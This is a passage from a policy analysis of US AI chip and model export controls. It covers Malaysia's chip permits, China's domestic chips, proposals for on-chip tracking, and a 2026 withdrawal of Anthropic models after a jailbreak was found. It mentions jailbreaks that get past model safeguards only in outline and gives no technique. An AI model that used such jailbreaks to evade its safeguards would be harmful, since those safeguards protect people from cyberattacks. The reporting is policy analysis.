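On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). He said the authorities were struggling to enforce the new rules without proper customer records. The admission is awkward because Malaysia's own permit system was by then 16 months old, but the complaint is fair. The United States threatens to punish governments that tolerate evasion, yet Nvidia and BIS are much better placed than Malaysian customs to know who bought the chips. The new licence applications will give BIS better records, but they will help Malaysia only if BIS shares them.

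The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips produced in the country by American companies go only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He said Malaysia had no other choice if it wanted its semiconductor industry to advance, but that it would not accept similar limits on companies from China or anywhere else. In Lake's terms, Anwar accepted American authority over American companies but not over others. The condition concerns chips made in Malaysia, whereas the November licences concern chips sent there, so he seems to have been talking about a wider negotiation.

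By 6 December he was calling the restrictions "quite worrying" and had asked two ministers to assess the effects on an industry in which tens of thousands of workers could suffer, according to Malaysiakini's *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions* (2026). He was also discussing a joint approach with Singapore's prime minister and seeking a common position among the members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian regional bloc, which includes four of the five listed countries. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access and pool their capacity regionally. A common ASEAN position would be a first step towards such guarantees, though members without large data centres have less reason to use up goodwill pursuing it.

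Malaysia has little evidence that complying protects its access. It introduced a permit system but still lost its licence-free access, while the Emirates, which had faced similar suspicions about G42, gained such access after helping in a war. BIS might answer, perhaps rightly, that Malaysia's permits did not stop the smuggling. But BIS published no evidence about individual countries, so Malaysia can't tell what it needed to do differently.

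Brazil has even less to rely on. In July 2025 CNAS named it one of six countries the United States should court, and recommended a tailored partnership to bring it closer. Sixteen months later BIS added it to the list.

### Why so few buyers have turned to Chinese chips

If coercion drives dependent states to hedge, we would expect the five countries and the Gulf states to buy Chinese hardware, but there are few public examples. In the best known, a Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend AI processors by 2026 as part of a national AI system. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry described the project as a private company's initiative. BIS had warned a week earlier that using Ascend chips could breach American export rules.

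That warning gives the United States leverage that chip prices do not reflect. By threatening anyone who uses Huawei's chips, the United States lowers the value of the alternative (O in the compliance condition) without having to improve its own offer.

Limited supply was the other obstacle. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei had approached buyers in the Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had only a few thousand of an older chip to offer, at a time when China's own developers were short of compute. The lack of orders is what one would expect from buyers with no alternative supplier, so it doesn't show that these governments are content with American terms. Orders could increase quickly if Chinese output grew.

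Malaysia has hedged in other ways. Anwar insists that Chinese companies can keep investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own market, which keeps a relationship open without putting a Huawei processor in a national data centre. CNAS warned in 2025 that relying too much on restrictions would alienate partners and encourage alternative supply chains. So far, restrictions have done more to alienate partners than to encourage alternative supply chains.

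### The exemption for American companies

Under the November rule, an American cloud company can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company's supplier has to apply for one. Even if BIS grants every application, the delay puts the Malaysian company at a disadvantage because the hardware ages within a few years. This naturally raises the suspicion that Washington wrote a security rule that also hands the region's data centre market to American companies.

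There is a reasonable case for exempting chip sales to American companies' overseas data centres from licensing. American prosecutors can pursue the parent company's executives and assets, so the company already has strong reasons not to resell chips, and a licence would add little. Its supplier must still report the transaction, so BIS has some information about where the chips are. The control on rented compute also applies to these data centres, which will have to turn away Chinese customers or have their suppliers seek licences, and this suggests the rule was not designed purely for profit.

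The defence explains why American companies might need less supervision than a new Malaysian firm with unknown owners, but not why they need less than other trusted companies. Japan is a close American ally, and its companies were on the favoured list even under the Diffusion Rule, but a Japanese data centre operator in Malaysia now needs a licence that its American competitor does not. The Diffusion Rule at least let foreign operators earn approval by passing security audits. BIS could have offered the same exemption to any company that met the same standard, and the reporting requirement would have worked just as well. Nationality is simpler to administer, which matters for an agency this small, but on balance I think the exemption supports the charge of self-interest.

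The control on rented compute also covers only part of the problem that BIS described. It applies to chips sent abroad, so it does not stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in a data centre in Virginia. This may reflect the limits of export law, which governs what leaves the country, rather than a wish to protect American cloud revenue, but a Malaysian operator that has just lost a customer may doubt that.

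Governments can accept the exemption even if they dislike it. It gives American companies another reason to build in Malaysia, and Anwar has cited a $15 billion Google project there as the kind of investment the country needs. The burden falls mainly on local operators and companies from third countries. But BIS has to rely on Malaysian customs officers to find diverted chips, and they are now enforcing a rule that puts their own country's companies at a disadvantage.

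## The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models

Cutting off access to finished models works much faster than withholding chips, as the United States showed in June 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person could use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By that night no customer anywhere could use either model.

### Nineteen days

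Anthropic had announced its first Mythos model in April. The model could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, so the company kept it from the public. It gave access to 12 American technology and finance companies, then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes friction over the list of users. The administration approved 111 more organisations, many of them abroad. It then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 others, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said that it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked.

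On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of wording requests that gets past the model's safeguards. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

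The letter also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Because the company could not check users' nationality, it blocked Americans too.

Talks in Washington reached an impasse on 16 June. On 26 June the department let approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after 19 days.

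Anthropic redeployed the model with a stricter filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic promised the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks, and staff and compute for joint research.

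### What the two sides disputed

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, a senior official told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of pleading.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives a different account, saying that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that the jailbreak the company had seen exposed a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic also told Axios that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release, and a person close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to deal with the problem.

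After studying Amazon's report, Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote in an open letter that Anthropic's models were good but not uniquely good at finding software flaws. They added that the order had taken useful tools away from defenders.

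The company had partly brought the reaction on itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that, according to the security researcher Peter Girnus, a firm that calls its product a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it.

Deciding what standard a developer should have to meet is harder. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, but Anthropic suspects no developer can currently build them. If one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model. The government eventually accepted a filter that blocked one technique, far less than it had reportedly asked for.

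### Safety rule, security condition or feud

The demand officials made before sending the letter passes the nationality test for a safety rule. They could have told any developer to fix a dangerous flaw or withdraw the product, and the demand would have protected Americans as much as foreigners. They also lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed the flaw.

On this reading, Washington used export law because it had nothing better. Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the government has to improvise with tools made for other purposes.

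The letter fails the test because it would have let Americans keep using a model that officials considered dangerous. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country.

The withdrawal also covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain its inclusion. Concern about who was using the models explains it better. The National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. The administration had first threatened such controls about two weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with alleged links to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos.

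The Trump administration was also already feuding with Anthropic. In February, Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company wanted its Pentagon contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Officials quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) complained as much about Anthropic's attitude as about its software. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

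That last point has since weakened. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that by 1 July the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI was not out of favour, since its chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit two weeks earlier. A White House official also denied any link with the Pentagon dispute.

The security interpretation explains most of the letter's scope, and the safety interpretation explains the terms on which the government withdrew it. Politics may explain the 90-minute deadline, since officials who trusted the company would probably have given it longer. The case is therefore mixed, but it comes closer to safety enforcement than anything the United States has asked of foreign chip buyers.

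### Why one letter reached the whole world

Users of a closed model have no copy of it and send every request to servers that the developer controls, so the developer can end all use at once. Customers who used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same moment as everyone else, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. American export controls on encryption failed in the 1990s partly because people could copy and publish the software, and open-weight models would be hard to control for the same reason.

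The withdrawal is the clearest demonstration so far of the reach of American control. One letter to one company stopped a service for hundreds of millions of people in under five hours. Anthropic could hardly have kept serving foreign customers in secret, whereas smugglers can hide chips from export control officers. The government had this power because Anthropic is an American developer, though American developers lead partly because the United States has so much compute.

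The controls had a large effect but a much weaker legal basis. Under the deemed export doctrine, showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user who queries a model sees neither its code nor its trained parameters, and BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not. A customer sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the controls. Anthropic complied regardless of the legal merits because a violation could have brought criminal penalties.

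The United States used its power over the supplier here, and this method of enforcement had two weaknesses. Officials learned of the jailbreak through a chance remark on an unrelated call, so the case is little evidence that they can detect a dangerous model. They also could not target the measure, since a restriction on foreigners shut out Americans as well. No foreign government had to change its behaviour, so the episode is poor evidence that the United States could make a dependent state follow a safety rule.

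### No criteria and no exception for allies

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. The letter did not specify which dangerous use the models made possible. A hospital in Paris or a bank in Toronto could not know what would lead to another withdrawal or how to prevent one.

The order also made no exception for allies at first. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had helped probe Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Canada's cyber defence agency had been using Anthropic's most advanced model as a trusted partner. *AI takes centre stage at G7* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the European Union was about to join Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on chip and mineral supply chains, when the order hit EU countries along with everyone else.

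The June order raised q, the risk of losing access despite compliance, for every foreign user, and no ally could have lowered that risk by behaving better. This is the main reason the episode may have reduced US leverage.

The immediate damage was modest, as Anthropic's other models and its competitors' models stayed available. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* judged that Europe was not much worse off for the moment. It also criticised European leaders for failing to negotiate early access to Mythos, which the EU had received about two months after the first American organisations. However, some businesses had already built Fable 5 into their daily work, and Woodward and Rogoyski note that most had no contractual claim when it was withdrawn.

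### What allied governments said

French President Emmanuel Macron, who hosted the G7 summit that began three days later, called the order "strictly nationalist". He also said it was good that American officials had recognised the dangers of frontier models, and he asked the United States to share access with other democracies, as the AP reported in Newsday (2026). He led talks on giving trusted partners access and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation failed.

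Prime Minister Mark Carney of Canada was milder, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but that Canada would be wrong not to learn from the episode and diversify. Three American companies receive about 85 per cent of Canada's spending on cloud infrastructure, and another three supply about 88 per cent of the AI models its businesses use, according to RBC's *Sovereign AI* (2026).

European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier accepted that serious AI risks could justify controls but said the controls should not discriminate against trusted partners. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British researchers, companies and hospitals were testing.

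Macron and the Commission objected to the exclusion of allies but accepted the idea of restricting dangerous models. That matters for Lake's theory that subordinate states obey commands they regard as rightful. These governments might have accepted an American order that took a dangerous model away from everyone, including Americans, under published criteria, but they rejected one that restricted access by nationality. Still, agreeing with a principle at a summit is easy, and none of them has had to accept a burdensome safety rule from Washington.

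### What money and contracts show

Woodward and Rogoyski see the reaction as confirming Farrell and Newman's argument that coercion encourages exit, but the timing of the programmes and deals makes that harder to establish.

| Who | What happened | When |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Began investing £500 million in domestic AI companies | April, before the order |
| European Commission | Proposed a package on chips, cloud services, AI and open source | Early June, before the order |
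| Canada | Launched a $2.3 billion AI strategy | 4 June, before the order |
| Mistral, a French developer | Was discussing a near doubling of its valuation, to €20 billion | Reported just before the order |
| Rio de Janeiro | Published its own AI model | 14 June, after the order |
| France | Promised more funding for its AI industry | 17 June, after the order |
| Cohere, a Canadian developer | Reported a "huge" number of enquiries | The week after the order |

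The large public programmes began before the order, so it cannot have caused them. It may have made them easier to defend. Carney, for example, could point to a real cut-off when defending Canada's. Rio's model is also weak evidence of the order's effect. Graylin and Rosenwasser present its release as a response to the order, but the city adapted an existing Chinese model and published the result within two days of the order. It may have chosen the date because of the order, but it must have done most of the work earlier. Enquiries to Cohere are a better sign of a change in demand, though customers can enquire without buying.

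AI Frontiers reported that before the order, the EU had also scaled down its planned AI "gigafactories" (very large public-private data centres) and repeatedly delayed a law on cloud and AI development. Bertuzzi found that European governments were far from agreeing on how much to pay to reduce their dependence.

### What has lasted

The clearest lasting changes are in the United States. An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release, and Anthropic's promises go further. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. In November BIS brought rented compute under its licensing rules, this time with a published threshold. However, that rule covers chips and does not give allies a right to keep using a model.

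Allied governments can still lose access in the same way, and Europeans disagree about what to do. Anton Leicht has suggested that Europe could use its industrial data and expertise to secure a place alongside the American developers. In October the economist Cristina Caffarra argued in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that this would leave Europe more captive than before.

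### What a middle power can build or buy

"Sovereign AI" can mean training a rival to Fable 5, running somebody else's model on a computer within the country, or anything in between. The costs below are Woodward and Rogoyski's rough estimates, and the last column shows how useful each option would likely be in another cut-off like June's.

| Option | Approximate cost | In another cut-off |
|---|---|---|
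| Train models that match the leaders | Over $1 billion for a single large training run by 2027, and $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of 100,000 chips | Would replace the lost model, if the programme kept pace |
| Run published or licensed models on domestic machines | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Would keep essential services going with a weaker model |
| Adapt a published model to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Would help only if the state also had machines to run it |
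| Test models independently and train specialists | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Would replace nothing, but would help to choose a substitute |

Almost no one can match the leading developers. The cost of frontier training is multiplying by 2 to 3.5 each year, so a programme that took four years to deliver would face a frontier 16 to 150 times as expensive as the one it budgeted for. Growth may slow as developers run short of power and capital, but the gap is already wide. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

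Pooling has limited benefits. The EU originally planned four or five gigafactories of about 100,000 chips each. Even five would have held fewer chips in total than Colossus 2, the American company SpaceXAI's data centre, which has about 550,000. Europe would also have to import the chips, and its industrial electricity costs roughly twice as much as America's.

Domestic data centres alone do not end dependence either. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in a CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

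Running a published model on domestic machines is an ally's most practical protection against another withdrawal. The state should store the parameters itself, because a government could shut down a download site or a hosted service as easily as it cut off Fable 5. It also needs enough machines, since the largest published models, many of them Chinese, can require 64 or more AI chips per installation. A licensed American model on domestic machines offers less protection, because the June letter also covered transfers of the models within a foreign country. The best published models are still weaker than the leading closed models at cyber tasks, and cyber defense is where an ally would miss Fable 5 most.

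A small insurance policy of this kind is easy to justify. Suppose, using the invented values from the compliance condition, that American supply is worth 100 a year to a state and its fallback is worth 40. With a 19-day cut-off every year, the state would lose 60 × 19/365, or about 3, a year. A fallback worth 80 would reduce the loss to about 1, so the state could justify spending up to 2 a year on it. That might fund a modest national facility but not an attempt to compete with the American developers. The state could justify spending more if cut-offs lasted for months or came during a cyberattack.

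Another option is to negotiate. Geist (2026) wants legal assurances that Canadian firms will face the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, access ahead of other allies. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that dependent states ask for published criteria, consultation before any restriction, exceptions for allies and remedies if access stops. These states would have some leverage, since the Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines and foreign customers supply a growing part of American developers' revenue. But a promise from one administration may not bind the next. The AI Diffusion Rule set terms for a middle group of countries, and a new administration dropped the rule within four months.

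### Why Europe built Galileo

Allies have duplicated an American service before. The Global Positioning System (GPS) is an American military system that anyone can use for free. Until May 2000 the United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal, causing errors of up to about 100 metres. Even after that, it could still deny the service in a crisis.

In 2002 the EU committed to building Galileo, its own alternative to GPS, despite American objections. Russia revived its GLONASS satellites, and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars. They argue that the possibility of being denied GPS was enough to prompt this spending, because no assurance from the controlling state is fully credible. If they are right, the return of Fable 5 on 1 July will not remove the motive to build alternatives, especially since Washington has now cut off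 its allies' access to AI models, something they only feared with GPS.

Galileo offered its first services in December 2016, more than 14 years after the EU decided to build it. It did not replace GPS, and most modern phones use both. Europe kept using the American service but could now cope without it.

AI is harder to duplicate than satellite navigation. A satellite system that gives accurate positions today will still be useful in ten years, so Europe could build Galileo late and still catch up. But a model that only matched Fable 5 in 2040 would be of little use against that year's attackers. Galileo is therefore a better guide to what allies will want than to what they can achieve. It is also a closer analogy for a domestic fallback than for an attempt to train frontier models.

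Galileo also shows the risk of relying on a partner's system. Britain helped pay for Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government service when it left the EU. Britain then studied building its own satellite system, estimated to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, but abandoned the plan in 2020. A country joining a shared European AI programme would need to agree in advance what happens to its access if it falls out with the other members.

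## China: building a rival supply

After the June withdrawal, America's allies mostly looked for a fallback. China has tried to replace the American supply altogether. It has had more time, more money and a stronger motive than the allies, so it is the best available test of whether a country can stop relying on that supply.

### Four years of controls

The United States cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019 and from TSMC's factories in 2020. In October 2022 BIS extended the restrictions from single companies to all of China, barring exports of the most capable AI chips and the machines needed to make them. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) describes this as a break with the earlier practice of keeping China one or two generations behind. President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the new aim was to "maintain as large of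 a lead as possible".

Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits, and BIS lowered the limits in October 2023 to catch them. Nvidia then made the H20, which has about a seventh of the processing power of the H200 but fast memory, so it is better for running models than for training them. The Trump administration blocked the H20 in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and approved the H200 in December.

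### Chinese chips against imports

The research firm IDC counted about two million AI chips shipped to Chinese data centres in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

| Supplier | Share of chips shipped | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% (678,000) | Down 44% in a year |
| Huawei | 28% (572,000) | Up from just over 300,000 |
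| Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon | 19% together | Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks grew |
| Others | 19% | |

Nvidia's Jensen Huang estimated that the company once had about 95 per cent of China's AI chip market, according to *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huawei's Eric Xu said in September that its Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). IDC's count doesn't support this for the first half of the year, though Xu may have meant later months or sales by value.

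Chip counts also don't measure how much computing power each company supplied. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), IDC did not say which products made up Nvidia's share, or whether they included its newest chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, while the H20 has about a fifth as much as the 910C. If Nvidia had shipped only H200s, it would have supplied more than 1.5 times as much compute as Huawei. If it had shipped only H20s, Huawei would have supplied more than four times as much as Nvidia. The actual ratio is probably between these two, so we can't tell from IDC's figures which company supplied more compute.

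Chinese factories still lack extreme ultraviolet machines, so they have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which costs more and ruins more chips. TSMC made many of the processors in Huawei's earlier Ascend chips, reportedly believing they were for another Chinese company. Some of Huawei's past sales therefore overstate what China could make by itself.

### A gap of months between models

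China trails the United States by less in AI models than in chips. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. The gap was still a matter of months in late 2026.

A developer with less compute can keep this close partly because following takes less compute than leading. It can read published research and train on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models. If copying explains much of the progress, China still depends on American models even where it no longer depends on American chips.

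The gap between released models also doesn't fully measure the controls' effect. American companies have stronger models they haven't released. A country with a tenth of the compute may be able to train one excellent model, but not to run it for hundreds of millions of users while experimenting on the next one.

### Did the controls slow China or spur it on?

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, because smugglers get around them and developers can compensate for weaker chips with more efficient algorithms. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a highly competitive model at a far lower price than its American rivals.

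DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence against export controls than it seems. Phillips-Robins and Tan point out that the company probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before BIS tightened the controls in 2023. Chips last for years, so a control takes years to have its full effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. Chatham House also accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

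The sales figures give better support to the claim that the controls sped up self-reliance, since Huawei's shipments nearly doubled in a year. Huang often made this argument, but Nvidia had billions of dollars in sales at stake. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and the cut-off of Huawei had already shown its leaders the danger of relying on American suppliers.

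The export controls probably changed how Chinese companies behaved. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a domestic chip when Nvidia's was better and came with familiar software. The controls gave Huawei customers who had no alternative, and those customers helped it improve its products. The controls therefore seem to have reduced the compute China had in the years after 2022 and made it more likely that China would eventually supply itself.

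American officials may have underestimated how quickly China was building its own chip supply. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that the administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 800,000. IDC later counted over 300,000 Huawei shipments in the first half of that year. Some of those chips may have come from stock, but if officials misjudged Huawei's output this badly, they will also have misjudged their own leverage.

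### The offer of the H200

The administration argued that selling the H200 would win market share for American chipmakers while preserving the American lead, because Nvidia already had a more powerful generation of chips, Blackwell. Under rules issued in January 2026, Chinese customers could buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sold in the United States. The government also put a 25 per cent tariff on the chips.

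Phillips-Robins and Tan thought the limit too generous. They estimated that it could have allowed the sale of two million chips when the United States had 9 to 12 times China's compute. They proposed selling only chips that match what China can already make in large numbers, and capping the number sold to keep the American advantage around eight or nine to one. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wanted sales to stop whenever the ratio fell below ten to one. Applying either rule would require a good estimate of China's compute, and nobody has one.

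Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million of Nvidia's H200 chips, but their government was much less keen. Reuters reported in January that customs officers had told import agents the H200 was not permitted, and later that Beijing had approved a first batch. Chinese companies still need official approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, according to *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (China Money Network, 2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

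China gave up a lot of compute by doing this. Two million H200s have as much processing power as about 2.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, which would take Huawei more than two years to ship at its 2026 rate. To accept that loss, Beijing must care a lot about not depending on the supplier. It may also have wanted to protect Huawei's sales or keep something to bargain with, and these motives are hard for outsiders to separate. But the episode suggests that once a rival has decided to stop relying on a supplier, an offer of better chips won't easily change its mind.

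### Putting enforcement inside the chip

Export controls end at the border, where officials can inspect a shipment once. Several proposals would build some of the enforcement into the chips.

Belfield's proposed location check relies on timing. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the message and reply take 10 milliseconds or less there and back, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly can't be in China, unless somebody has copied its key. A slow reply only raises suspicion, because a congested network can also cause one.

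Belfield's other feature goes further by requiring regular approval for a chip to keep working. Each approval might cover only a fixed amount of computing, and a smuggled chip would become useless when its approval ran out. Whoever issues the approvals could also shut down a lawful customer's chips.

Neither mechanism would show whether a developer had trained a dangerous model. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes a way to check this. Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat parts of the calculation to see whether the fingerprints matched. This could enforce a safety rule limiting the size of training runs, but it remains a research proposal.

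Location checks are the most mature. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, who supports such a mandate, said Nvidia's staff had told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. On 30 November it announced that foreign AI chip rental companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

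### The bills before Congress

Three bills are close to becoming law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than 50 years. Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026, Faisal reported. The final text was not yet public.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers renting such chips to Chinese companies abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and would give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls.

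The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. In the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, a location check is one of about four options, and periodic inspections of the buyer's site would also satisfy the requirement. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an owner who can predict an inspection can move the evidence beforehand. Commerce would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and a chip already abroad would apparently need the mechanism only if somebody resold or moved it.

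All three are security conditions, because they restrict where chips and machines go but would let an approved buyer use them for any purpose. The MATCH Act also tests American authority over allies. ASML expects about 20 per cent of this year's revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government would be giving up its own company's sales to meet a deadline set in Washington. Negotiators have softened the bill, which would now let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier draft banned such servicing.

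### How Beijing read the H20

China has already treated tracking and remote shutdown features in chips as a security risk. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed H20 sales to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that the technology for tracking and remote shutdown was mature. Lawmakers had introduced the Chip Security Act in Congress that May.

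Nvidia replied that its chips contained no kill switches or backdoors, and nobody has published evidence of any in the H20. Chinese officials nevertheless urged companies to avoid the chip, and Nvidia reportedly told suppliers to stop work on it. Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had just called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip and said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

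The objection may have been a pretext, but a bill that had not passed was enough for Beijing to treat an ordinary product as a possible tool of American control. If Congress does require tracking, Chinese buyers will have a better reason to avoid American chips, and the chips they buy instead will contain no American mechanism. Built-in checks therefore work better on buyers who still want American chips, such as data centres in Malaysia, than on China, the rival whose conduct worries Washington most.

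### Models that anyone can download

China also offers other countries a way around American control, so far more through models than through chips. Most of its leading developers publish their models' parameters. Researchers at MIT and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up 17 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8 per cent for American ones. Downloads are a crude measure of use, since one copy may serve a million users and another none. Microsoft estimated that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

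Governments are using these models too. In 2025 AI Singapore, a national research programme, built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen, after previously relying on models from Meta and Google. Rio de Janeiro adapted a Chinese model in June 2026. In July China agreed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026).

Downloadable Chinese models weaken any rule that the United States enforces by denying access to American models. A government that lost access to Fable 5 could run a Chinese model some months behind it, and American officials could not attach conditions to a copy it had already downloaded. A lag of a few months hardly matters for translation or customer service, but it does for cyber defence.

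Chinese AI chips are scarcer abroad than Chinese models, because Huawei can barely meet demand at home and has had few to export. A country that runs a Chinese model usually does so on American hardware. Washington's leverage over access to models is therefore shrinking faster than its leverage over chips, and a rise in Huawei's output would weaken both.

Open models are also a safety problem that American leverage can't solve. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for American reference models. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the result. Whatever the exact figures, anyone who has a model's parameters can remove its safeguards. Only the Chinese government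 could make Chinese developers test a model before publishing it.

### What China can withhold

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week because it lacked magnets. In October 2025 China announced that it would also control goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of their value. This rule closely copied the American claim to jurisdiction over foreign chips made with American technology.

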